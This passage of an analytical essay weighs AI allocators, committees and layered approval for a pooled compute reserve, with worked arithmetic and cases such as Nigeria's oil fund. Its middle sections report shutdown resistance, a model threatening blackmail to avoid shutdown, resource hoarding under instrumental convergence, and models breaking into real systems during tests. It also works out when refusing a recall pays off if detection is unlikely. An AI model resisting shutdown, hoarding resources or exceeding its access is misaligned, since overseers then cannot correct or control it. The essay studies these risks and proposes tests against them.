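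Pooling only one kind of resource across teams can increase total reserves in the same way. Suppose each of the 16 teams has five budgets, for example for tokens, GPU time and advertising, and can cover a shortage in one with a surplus in another. If each budget has a standard deviation of 20 units and all needs are unrelated, a team needs a reserve of about 89 units, and the 16 teams hold 1,431. If the organisation pools only the token reserves, each team still needs 80 units for its other four budgets. The total becomes 1,280 + 160 = 1,440 units, slightly more than before, and the allocator now controls a stock that didn't exist before. Pooling all five would cut the total to about 358.

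Few teams can use any budget for any purpose. They can't pay for advertising with GPU hours, for example, and pooling one budget does no harm where budgets can't substitute for each other. But an organisation that plans to start by pooling tokens should first check which shortfalls in other budgets its teams have been using tokens to cover.

### Controlling the reserve and controlling the whole budget

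An allocator that controls only the reserve can lose at most 160 units in the basic example. If it also distributes the teams' ordinary budgets, it controls another 1,600 units every week.

A fair comparison must include the ordinary budgets, whoever controls them. A team that runs its own finances controls 140 units, with 100 for expected use and 40 in reserve. At a 5% risk, 16 such teams have an expected loss of 112 units, counting one week's spending. If the organisation pools only the reserves, the expected loss is 80 units from the ordinary budgets plus 8 from the pool, or 88. If one allocator controls everything, the expected loss is also 88, which is 5% of 1,760 units.

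The average loss is the same, but the worst single failure is 11 times as large. The teams can continue their planned work after a loss of 160 units, but a loss of 1,760 stops all of it. Total control also leaves much less room for extra risk, because it breaks even with fully separate finances at a risk of 6.4%, compared with 20% for the reserve alone. Its risk would be about 26% on Moore and Christin's slope, for an expected loss of about 450 units.

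The difference grows the longer owners take to notice that someone has captured the allocator. If they take four weeks, the allocator will have directed 6,400 units of ordinary spending by then.

Much of the evidence for AI allocators comes from systems that controlled all the resources. The coordinator in Paliskara and colleagues' tests decided what to do with all 100 million tokens, and its advantage came largely from cancelling low-value work that was already scheduled. An allocator confined to the reserve couldn't stop one team's routine checks to free tokens for another team's urgent tests. It would be safer, but its owners shouldn't expect the whole improvement that Paliskara and colleagues measured.

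An organisation can also hand its whole budget to the allocator gradually. If it cuts each team's ordinary budget from 100 units to 80 to save money, the teams will have to ask the allocator for the other 20. The allocator then decides on 320 units of ordinary work as well as the surprises it was meant to cover.

### A limit on each payment

A single mistake can empty a reserve if nothing limits the size of a payment. In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet, sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320.

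Early explanations differed. ForkLog (2026) reported an X user's guess that the agent had misread a number and sent a thousand times too much. The agent's operator, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traced the error to a crash that left the agent with no record of already owning the tokens. It bought about $300 worth for the stranger, checked its balance only afterwards and treated everything in the wallet as the new purchase. Pash's account is better supported because Pash could examine the agent's files and sessions. A Carnegie Mellon team also relied on it when reviewing agent failures in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026).

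The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Pash put it at $450,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 and adds that the recipient reportedly sold the tokens for about $40,000. Even at the lowest figure, the agent gave away more than a hundred times what it had planned to.

A limit of $500 per payment, enforced by the wallet, would have stopped the transfer regardless of what the agent believed about its balance. The limit must be in dollars, and a separate program must convert tokens to dollars, because the agent miscounted its own tokens. Hua and colleagues propose a system that checks an agent's recorded payments against a cap and compensates users from the provider's deposit if the agent has exceeded the cap. That may recover some of the money after a mistake, but a reserve also needs a check before the money leaves.

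For the 16 teams, a cap of 40 units per grant would seldom block a legitimate request, because a team's real needs rarely exceed its forecast by more than that. A person could approve the rare larger grant. The loss from one mistaken grant would then be no greater than the loss of one local reserve. Someone who had taken control of the allocator could still empty the pool with four grants in a row, so the organisation would also need a daily limit on total grants. With a limit of 80 units, emptying the pool would take two days.

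## Whether an AI allocator would give the reserve back

A daily limit slows an allocator that gives the reserve away, but it doesn't help with one that keeps too much, even when the owners ask for the reserve back.

Suppose the owners of the 160-unit pool recall 60 units. The allocator returns 20 and replies that it needs the other 40 in case teams run over. It may be too cautious, the owners may have set it a bad target, or it may be keeping the units because they are useful for some other goal. The owners couldn't tell from the reply which of these was the cause, and each would need a different remedy.

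### Caution and bad targets

The reply has some merit. The standard deviation of the teams' combined need is 80 units, so a pool of 160 runs short in 2.3% of weeks, while a pool of 100 would run short in 10.6%. A good allocator would warn the owners about the higher risk of a shortfall and still return the 60 units.

An overcautious allocator has the right aim but overestimates the uncertainty. If padded requests have raised its target to 240 units, it will calculate that the pool was already 80 units short before the recall. Better forecasts would correct the overestimate.

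Better forecasts wouldn't help if the owners had told the allocator never to run short. A pool of 240 units runs short about once in 14 years and a pool of 320 about once in 600 years, so extra units always lower the risk a little. An allocator scored only on shortages therefore never has a reason to return anything. The owners also have to charge it for idle units. If holding a unit for a week costs *h* and being one unit short costs *s*, another unit is worth holding as long as the chance of needing it is above h/s. The best reserve *R* is the one at which

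P(overrun > R) = h/s

where the overrun is the amount by which the teams' combined need exceeds the forecast. A pool of 160 units is right if a missing unit costs 44 times as much as holding one. If it costs only ten times as much, the right pool is about 103 units, close to what the recall would leave. If holding units costs nothing, no pool is large enough.

Training can also give an AI a goal that nobody chose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An allocator rewarded in training for having units ready in an emergency might likewise learn to collect units. Thorstad thinks current language models are much less prone to this, because they were trained on text about nearly every subject and can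 explain why keys without chests are pointless. That is somewhat reassuring, although a model can still make a mistake that it is able to explain.

### Why resources might serve almost any goal

The third possibility is that the allocator keeps the units as a means to something else. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow recounts how Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and later Nick Bostrom argued that one can predict some of an intelligent agent's behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants. They argued that it will probably try to acquire more resources, because these would improve its chances of achieving almost any goal, and they expected it to protect its own survival and existing goals for the same reason. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*. On this view, an allocator would have a reason to resist a recall whether it ultimately cared about the teams' work, its own score or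 something its owners had never thought of.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument into mathematics. It models an agent that always acts optimally as it moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. The paper takes a set of rewards, considers every way of assigning them to the states, and counts how many assignments favour each action, so it doesn't have to assume any particular goal.

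Suppose an allocator can either return some units or hold them and later use them to fund a test, train a model or buy advertising. If these four outcomes have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Returning the units has the highest reward in six of these, and one of the other three outcomes has it in the remaining 18. So holding the units is optimal for three quarters of the possible goals, because it keeps more choices open.

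Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many goals. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among *n* outcomes can expect a reward of

n/(n + 1)

The allocator can expect 0.5 if it returns the units and 0.75 if it holds them and has three possible uses for them. With nine uses it could expect 0.9, so each further use adds less.

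Turner and colleagues proved that when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many assignments of rewards to states as the other action. They also proved that an agent maximising its long-run average reward tends to avoid states it can never leave, such as shutdown. The theorems cover optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

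They also pointed out that designers don't pick rewards at random. Owners who successfully reward an allocator for obeying recalls have chosen one of the six favourable assignments, so the other 18 no longer matter. But training may not produce the goal the owners intended. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorem by assuming that training settles an agent's goal only for situations it has already met, and that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible, because models carry over what they learn to new situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, an allocator that returned 20 units in training would probably return 60 in use. Its response to the first recall of the entire reserve during a crisis is harder to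 predict with confidence.

### Objections to the argument

The count depends heavily on how one divides up the outcomes. If the allocator can return the units to any of ten accounts, ten outcomes involve returning them and three involve holding them, so returning is best for 10 out of 13 possible goals, or 77%. By this count, opening more accounts would make hoarding less likely. In Thorstad's version, designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, and the theorem then implies that going there is best for most goals. If a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, we can't tell much about what it will do by counting them.

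Gallow objects that a resource can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile anything, because that would delay the milk. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin raises the related problem that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Holding units idle improves the chance of meeting an emergency next week but reduces the work that teams can do now, so it isn't obvious that it promotes useful work.

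Gallow tested the argument by drawing an agent's desires at random and working out which choices would be rational. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources, but found one towards choices that leave more choices for later. In an example called "Take or Wait?", the agent can take the day's prize or wait for a different one the next day, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, the first is its favourite only one time in five, so it waits on the first day 80% of the time.

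This bias could make an allocator slow to spend, although the agent in Gallow's game does take its favourite prize when the time comes. The bias can also favour returning units, because obeying a recall leaves the allocator with more choices if refusing would lead the owners to replace it. But an agent that likes options may take large risks to get them. Gallow shows that an agent offered a choice between a safe ending and a round of Russian roulette, with the same offer again if it survives, will tend to choose roulette. An allocator with this bias might gamble the reserve instead of guarding it.

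In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. If one position gives an agent all the options of another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can work roughly like this, though the claim involves "quite a bit of idealization".

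The size of the acceptable risk is easy to work out. Suppose that, by the allocator's own standards, keeping the units is worth *K*, returning them is worth *V* and having the owners replace it is worth *L*. If *p* is the chance that they replace it for refusing, it gains from refusing when

p < (K − V)/(K − L)

If an AI allocator values keeping the reserve unnoticed at 100, returning it at 90, and being noticed refusing at 0, it gains by refusing when the chance of being noticed is below 10%. Owners can remove that gain by noticing refusals more often.

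Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options for agents with unknown goals. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the argument may then predict nothing. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and less when other powerful parties can leave the agent worse off for seeking power. The second case clearly fits an allocator that has 160 units and owners who can replace it. The argument therefore gives owners a good reason to test for hoarding, but not much reason to assume it.

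An agent's preferences can also change when someone asks it for something. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an allocator could value its units highly until the owners ask for them, then return them immediately because it learns from the request that the owners have a better use for them.

### What shutdown tests found

Shutdown tests measure whether models obey this kind of request. Thorstad reviews one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models solved a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88–95% of the time.

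Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

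That last result is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive, since the test condition gave them more reason to resist. A simpler explanation is that they had a task to finish and no clear instruction to put shutdown first. An allocator told to cover every shortage could resist a recall for the same reason. Its owners should state in advance that a recall overrides that duty, and each recall should specify the amount, the deadline and what to do about jobs already running. Even then, an allocator that refused 2% of weekly recalls would refuse about one a year.

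A 2025 experiment had a more troubling result. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The emails supplied a motive and a means, so the experiment shows what a model can do under pressure but doesn't measure how often it would do so at work.

All these models are more than a year old, and current ones may behave differently. A request to return part of a reserve also differs from a request to stop, because an allocator can comply partially or late. It could return 20 of the 60 units requested, or all 60 three days late, so a test that recorded only whether it obeyed would miss much of the problem.

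Some researchers try to train resistance away. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In Thorstad's example, a grid game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An agent trained this way is equally likely to choose either length, even though it could collect more coins in the longer game. An allocator trained similarly would have no reason to resist a recall, but it might also give up units that would have been worth more the following week.

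### Agents that took what nobody had given them

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the developer platform Hugging Face during an internal test, dpa (2026) reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies this as "unauthorized resource acquisition". It also lists the incident as an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent carries a goal from training into situations where it doesn't fit. The model was pursuing a task OpenAI had assigned, and OpenAI described the model as "hyperfocused".

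Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. It considered this closer to a failure of testing procedures than of the models' alignment, dpa reports, though it has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells the models. One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

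These incidents support the part of Omohundro's argument about means, since the models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission in order to finish a task. They are weak evidence about whether an AI would keep a reserve, because the reports don't describe owners asking for anything back. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents hoarded resources.

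The incidents do suggest when an allocator might overstep. Alexis (2026), in *Why AI agents go rogue*, reports that the risk grows when instructions are vague, when nobody has defined which actions are allowed, or when an agent has no safe way to stop at an obstacle. An allocator that thinks a recall is harmful should therefore have a safe option, such as registering an objection with the owners while returning the units on time.

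### A recall test

Owners could test an allocator by recalling a random share of the pool at random times. Suppose a simulated allocator serves the 16 teams for a year. In about half the weeks, the owners issue a genuine recall of between 10% and 90% of the pool, due within 24 hours. They record how long the allocator takes to return the units, how many are still missing at the deadline, and what reasons it gives.

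Delay and shortfall need separate scores, because a daily average can be the same for an allocator that returns units late and one that keeps some of them. If 60 units are recalled, an allocator that returns 20 immediately and the other 40 after 12 hours has withheld a third of the recall, averaged over the day. An allocator that returns 40 immediately and never returns the other 20 has the same average.

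The owners should also count the returned units themselves instead of relying on the allocator's report. Software for running agents can help. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent-training system with an interface that reports the resources each agent's isolated workspace is using and can stop a workspace to release them.

Stated reasons are easy to invent, so the test should change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour follows. If the allocator says it is keeping 40 units for a likely rerun on Thursday, the owners can repeat the same week with no rerun in prospect. Three other changes would help separate the possible causes:

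| Change to the test | Overcautious allocator | Allocator told never to run short | Allocator with another use for the units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate forecasts | Returns more | Little change | Little change |
| A charge for idle units | Little change | Returns more | Returns more only if the charge exceeds their value to it |
| Owners promise to cover any shortage | Returns more | Returns more | Still holds back |

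Promising to cover shortages is the most informative change, because it removes every legitimate reason for the allocator to keep the units. A real allocator may have several of these faults at once, and it may behave better if it recognises a test. Owners could make tests harder to recognise by making occasional recalls part of normal operations. A release time like the one in Paliskara and colleagues' lead instructions would return some units without any recall. Each recall drill adds risk, because a pool that is 60 units down for a full week is more than four times as likely to run short.

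### Recalls from one pool and from many holders

Owners lose more from a refusal when one allocator holds everything. If they recall 60 units from 16 separate holders that owe 3.75 each, and one holder refuses, the owners still get 56.25. If a single allocator holds all 60 and refuses, they get nothing, unless someone else has custody and can move the units without it. Using separate holders doesn't protect the owners if all the holders run on one model and refuse for the same reason.

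Owners are also more likely to discover that an allocator refuses recalls if there is only one allocator. If it refuses 10% of recalls at random, owners have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal in 29 recalls. Testing each of 16 holders as thoroughly would take 464 recalls.

Judging the refusal may be harder, though. If 15 holders return their share and one claims an emergency, the exception stands out. With a central allocator, owners have no other holders to compare it with, and it may be the only one with access to every team's requests. Owners who want to check its reasons need their own record of what the teams asked for and used.

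The owners also need to be able to replace the allocator. Noticing every refusal won't deter it if all 16 teams depend on it too much for the owners to remove it in a busy week. A simple fallback rule, such as giving each team an equal share of the pool for a few days, would let the owners remove it immediately.

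## Central reserves held by people

Owners who doubt that an AI would give the reserve back can keep it pooled but put people in charge. A finance office, board or compute committee then holds the 160 units and decides on requests. An AI may summarise or rank the requests, but people make each grant and release the units. The pool is still one large stock, so the organisation has as much to lose as before. The organisation now depends on people to guard the stock and share it out well.

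Large companies already run central reserves. Headquarters collects the cash that divisions earn, and the divisions compete for it. Economists call this an internal capital market, and they disagree about how well it works.

### The case for headquarters and the cost of lobbying

A company's headquarters can take money from one project and give it to another, whereas a bank can refuse the company a loan but can't move money between its projects. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, called this "winner-picking" and argued that it creates value even when headquarters can't raise extra money from outside. It can work even if the chief executive is self-interested, because one who wants to run a big company will usually also want a valuable one, and so has a reason to put a given amount of money where it earns most. Stein expected winner-picking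 to work better, at least sometimes, when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990) explained that some officials take bribes, favour friends or meddle because they feel that managers ought to manage. Choosing better officials would reduce those problems, they argued, but it wouldn't stop others from lobbying them. An official who decides on grants has to get information from the people who want the money, and they have a reason to slant it in their favour. Promising to ignore all pleading wouldn't stop it, because everyone knows that the official will want to help a team with a real emergency.

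Milgrom and Roberts call the results *influence costs*. People spend time lobbying that they could have spent working, and officials make worse decisions because lobbying distorts their information. Rules against lobbying also have drawbacks. Some universities make each school fund itself from its own revenue, which leaves professors less to gain from complaining to the centre but makes it harder to move money to a school that needs it. Sixteen separate reserves likewise give people less reason to lobby but make it harder to move resources to where they are needed.

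This argument also applies if the official is an AI. An AI allocator with discretion invites lobbying too, and the AI controllers in Ramp's tests mostly deferred to whatever advice they read. Unlike an AI, people have careers, friends and staff they want to keep.

### How a weak division gets too much

Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), showed how those personal interests can send money to the wrong place. In their model, a chief executive runs two divisions, each with its own manager. At first, each manager divides the working day between useful work and improving their prospects elsewhere, for example by giving talks at industry conferences. Later, the executive divides new investment between the divisions and has to keep both managers, because replacing one would hurt output. A manager stays if

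w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

Here *w* is the manager's cash pay and *I* is the investment in the division. The division's output is θk(I), where θ is its productivity, and the manager gets a small share γ of that output as status and perks. The term g(r) is what the manager could get elsewhere after spending time *r* looking for it.

Managers of weak divisions lose little by neglecting their work and get less satisfaction from running their divisions, so they are more likely to need something extra to stay. The executive can offer cash or a larger investment budget. In the model, the executive can pocket any cash not spent on pay, but bears only a small share of the loss when investment goes to the wrong division. The executive therefore prefers to offer the larger budget.

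Suppose there are 100 units to invest in two divisions. The weak division turns *I* units into 10√I of output, and the strong one turns them into 20√I. Total output is highest, at about 224, when the weak division gets 20 units and the strong one gets 80. Both managers and the executive value output at 5% of its amount, so the weak division's manager gets 2.2 from the job but has an outside offer worth 3.

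A cash payment of 0.8 would close the gap. Raising the weak division's budget to 36 units would also close it, but output would fall by 3.6. The executive bears only 5% of that loss, or about 0.2, so chooses the larger budget, although it costs the owners more than four times as much as the cash payment. The strong division's manager still gets 8 from the job and has no reason to leave.

If both managers were about to leave, taking units from one to satisfy the other wouldn't help, so the executive would pay both in cash and the investment would go to the right places. The model therefore predicts waste mainly when one division is strong and the other is weak.

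Rajan, Servaes and Zingales made a similar prediction for a different reason in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their model, headquarters subsidises the weaker division so that it will cooperate with the stronger one instead of looking after itself. Money flows to the better division when divisions have similar resources and opportunities, but it can flow to the worst when they differ a lot. According to NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, American diversified firms were worth 9.6% less on average than comparable specialised ones between 1979 and 1993, and firms with more varied divisions did worse. Some conglomerates still traded at a premium, so central allocation doesn't always destroy value.

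A finance director who grants a weak team extra compute to keep its lead engineer happy is in the same position as the executive, because the compute comes out of the organisation's pool and a raise would come out of the director's budget. An AI allocator has no budget of its own and no staff to retain, so it would have the same incentive only if its owners scored it on how satisfied the teams were.

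### One conglomerate's cash windfalls

Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010), in *Opening the Black Box*, got access to the internal accounts of a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees. They compared the planned and actual investment of its 20 business units from 2002 to 2006. They also measured the power and connections of the 43 managers who ran those units. One of their six indices counted years at the firm, years in powerful jobs and time spent in the same unit as a future board member. Another counted things a manager had in common with the chief executive, such as native language and university.

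During those years headquarters sold stakes in outside companies and received eight cash windfalls. The windfalls averaged two and a half times the firm's annual investment, and the units hadn't planned for them. In quarters with a windfall, investment rose by about 40% on average across all units. The more powerful and better-connected managers increased theirs about 40% more than their peers did.

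Favouritism is a more likely explanation than good managers having better projects, though the evidence comes from only one firm. Glaser and colleagues compared each unit with its own approved plan, which should already have reflected its opportunities, and found no sign that their measures merely picked up ability. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), gives no percentage in its abstract but adds that the powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse.

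The units had also padded their budgets, which exceeded what they invested 83% of the time. Powerful managers didn't pad significantly more than others, but well-connected managers got more out of their unused budgets when cash was plentiful.

Glaser and colleagues think the firm left more room for favours when it approved particular projects during the year, because that process was much quicker and less formal than annual budgeting. The firm spent from January to October or November drawing up the next year's budgets, with standard forms and several rounds of negotiation. A committee that decides on a reserve works under the conditions of the quicker process, because the requests are urgent and nobody has planned for them.

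### What finance chiefs report

Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed a wider group. In spring 2010 they wrote to 992 diversified companies in Western Europe, and 115 chief financial officers answered, more than half of them in German-speaking countries. The answers are the officers' own views, which the researchers couldn't check against accounts.

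Of these officers, 56% agreed that division managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital, and about half said that the forecasts in investment proposals are too optimistic. Many try to correct for this. Tying managers' pay to the results of the whole firm is important to 73% of them, and 53% demand a higher return from projects than the capital costs, much as Antle and Eppen recommend based on their model.

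As Stein described, 84% of firms also reported that they at least sometimes move money from divisions with plenty of cash to ones with better opportunities. But 47% at least sometimes divide money more evenly than financial criteria suggest, though only 12% do so often or always. Even division was more common among firms that move money this way (52%) than among those that rarely or never do (22%, though that group had only 18 firms). Of the officers who spread money evenly, more than a third said that people see a division's share as a sign of its future in the firm. A team that gets nothing from a compute pool may likewise conclude that its project will be cut next.

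A cautious grant can be a sign of good judgement rather than weakness. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which headquarters serves its owners best by favouring the most productive division when cash is plentiful and the least risky one when it is short. Similarly, a committee with 20 units left might be right to give them to a less productive team with a predictable job.

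### How much people can decide

In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, an average of 39% of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. The share was 46% in large firms and 29% in small ones, and it was lower where officers reported serious conflicts with their division managers. Almost all the firms required projects above a certain size to go to headquarters, and the median threshold was €500,000. The median headquarters received only 20 proposals a year.

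The 16 teams would produce many more. Each exceeds its forecast in about half of all weeks, which makes 416 requests a year if every overrun leads to one. The committee could decide only on the large ones and let software grant the rest:

| People decide on | Requests a year | Share of the units requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every overrun | 416 | 100% |
| Overruns above 20 units | 132 | 61% |
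| Overruns above 40 units | 19 | 14% |

With a threshold of 40 units, the committee would have about as many cases as the median headquarters, but software would grant 86% of the units, so the committee's control would be mostly nominal. With a threshold of 20, the committee would decide on most of the units, but it would have to review two or three cases a week. Deciding on every request would mean eight cases a week, and people who review that many routine requests get tired. Any threshold has to apply to a team's total for the week, or teams will split their requests to stay below it.

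Human decisions can also come too late. In the overnight test by Paliskara and colleagues, a finance office that opened at nine would have found the token budget gone and the jobs unfinished. A person can set priorities the evening before, but that helps less with surprises.

People running a reserve have information that never appears in a request. When Hoang and colleagues asked what mattered beyond financial criteria, 83% of officers rated top management's own strategic information as very or highly important, and 79% said the same of their opinion of the division manager. A committee may know that a product launch has been delayed without an announcement, or that one team calls everything an emergency. Owners could write some of this down for an AI. But a manager's connections can improve the committee's opinion of that manager, so the same knowledge that helps a committee spot an exaggerated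 request can also lead it to favour a friend.

### Nigeria's Excess Crude Account

Nigeria set up the Excess Crude Account in 2004 to save oil revenue whenever the price rose above the one assumed in the budget. The account belongs to the federal, state and local governments, and all three must agree to any withdrawal, as Nairametrics' *How Nigeria's Excess Crude Account got depleted* (2022) explains.

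Sources disagree about how much the account held in May 2007, when President Olusegun Obasanjo left office. Nairametrics gives $20 billion, while the finance ministry, quoted by Sweetcrude Reports, gave $9.43 billion. The ministry's figure fits better with a later Senate motion, reported by the Nigerian advocacy group PLAC, which said the account grew from $5.16 billion in 2005 to over $20 billion in 2008. The study *When rainy day funds run dry* also puts the peak at almost $20 billion.

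Nigeria's excess crude account worked as intended at first. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the finance minister credited with creating it, said that the savings paid for a stimulus of about 5% of GDP in the crisis of 2008 and 2009. But the balance was below $4 billion by 2010, and it didn't recover during the years of high oil prices that followed. The account held only $2 billion when prices began to fall in June 2014, according to *The Case for a Robust Oil Savings Fund for Nigeria* (2017) by NEITI, the country's watchdog for oil and mining revenue. Nairametrics' *Nigeria's excess crude account falls to $72 million* (2020) reported that just $72 million was left by July 2020.

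Emergencies explain only part of this. According to NEITI figures reported by Akintayo, 5.82 trillion naira went into the domestic account from 2005 to 2015, and 5.85 trillion came out. NEITI classed about 67% of the outflow as "unusual". Fuel subsidies were the largest item, at 3.45 trillion.

The rule that everyone must agree didn't protect the savings, because everyone who had to agree also stood to gain from spending them. State governors sued over the account in 2008, and Okonjo-Iweala later blamed them in particular for the failure to save. If the leads of the 16 teams made up the committee, they could spend the reserve in the same way. A vote to give each team 10 extra units would empty the pool, and every member's team would gain. At least one member should be responsible for the balance and have no team that draws on the pool.

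Outsiders had little chance to object because the government published almost no rules for deposits or withdrawals. Onwuemenyi (2017) reported that the Natural Resource Governance Institute ranked the account as tied for worst among the sovereign wealth funds it assessed. A company's owners can replace a finance committee more easily than Nigerians can replace 36 governors, but only if the owners can see what the committee is doing.

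### OpenAI's compute pledge

People can also fail by refusing to release what they promised. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", its word for keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under control. It pledged to give the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

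OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was easy to put off because it had no schedule. It could mean a fifth of the 2023 compute every year, a twentieth every year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last reading, managers could refuse nearly every request for three years without clearly breaking the promise. The 20% also referred to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. Owners who promise a team part of a reserve should state the amount and the dates, as they would in a recall.

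An AI allocator under the same managers might have done no better, since they could have told it to put other work first. It would probably have kept a more exact record of the refusals. But the public learned of this failure because people resigned and talked to reporters, which an allocator wouldn't do. Even when a named person is responsible for a reserve, the owners still need figures to hold that person to.

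### An AI writes the rule and people adopt it

People could also use an AI to write the allocation rule and then apply it without the AI. Google has done something similar with AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

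Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are half idle, and no new job can then use the spare processor time. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by testing candidates on a simulation of past workloads. It found a short formula that favours machines where a job would take similar shares of the free memory and the free processor time. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. In December 2025 Google's cloud business began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers.

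For the 16 teams, 0.7% would be about 12 units a week, far less than the 480 that pooling can save, though at Google's size 0.7% is a great many machines. How Google adopted the rule matters more here. Google DeepMind preferred readable code to a rule learned by a neural network, partly because engineers could interpret and debug the code and predict what it would do.

An organisation could have an AI search in the same way for a rule for dividing the reserve, such as how many units to hold back until Wednesday and how to ration the rest. It could test each candidate rule on last year's weeks. The committee would read the rule that performed best, adopt it and revise it every few months. Teams would get an answer in seconds, even at night, and nobody could get an exception by arguing for one.

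The lobbying would move to the meetings where the committee revises the rule, and to the numbers that teams feed into it. Scoring would also be harder than at Google, where everyone can agree that stranded capacity is waste, because a rule for the reserve needs a value for each team's work, and the teams will argue about that.

But they would have to argue about it in front of each other. Owners who watch only total output can miss an operator secretly doubling one team's weight. If the rule were short enough to read, the other teams could find the doubled weight.

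## Layered approval of spending

A short, readable rule can settle routine requests, but some requests will be too large or unusual for it. Under layered approval, several reviewers, who can be programs, AIs or people, must each approve these requests in turn. This does not make the reserve smaller, but it should make bad grants rarer.

### Limits, roles and escalation

The most basic layer is a limit that software enforces. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises companies to have a program outside the agent's control check the budget before each call, so that nobody can get around the limit by persuading the agent. A limit per reasoning cycle catches a runaway loop, a limit per task catches one request that grows too large, and a limit per day catches steady overuse. AWS also recommends a review before anyone gives agents new tools or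 models that cost much more to run. *Token Budgets* (2026) recommends applying the provider's cap to the whole account and a separate limit to each agent within that account.

Spending limits have to hold when agents delegate. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that, like Ye and Tan's contracts, stops an agent from handing out more than it has. An early version had an arithmetic error that could increase the delegating agent's allowance. The developers have fixed it, but owners should test their limits as carefully as they test their agents.

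Whoever proposes a payment shouldn't also be able to approve it. In *Concordat*, the model can request certain steps, but only an approver supplied by the application can decide on them. PYMNTS worries about an AI that can add a supplier, approve its invoices and release the payments. Such an AI has no second reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from what they approve. Nigeria's governors benefited from every withdrawal they agreed to.

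Larger requests then go through more layers. The 16 teams make about 416 requests a year, which an organisation might divide like this:

| Size of request | Who must approve | Requests a year | Share of the units requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20 units | A rule | 284 | 39% |
| 20 to 40 units | The rule and an AI reviewer | 113 | 47% |
| Above 40 units | The rule, the AI reviewer and a person | 19 | 14% |

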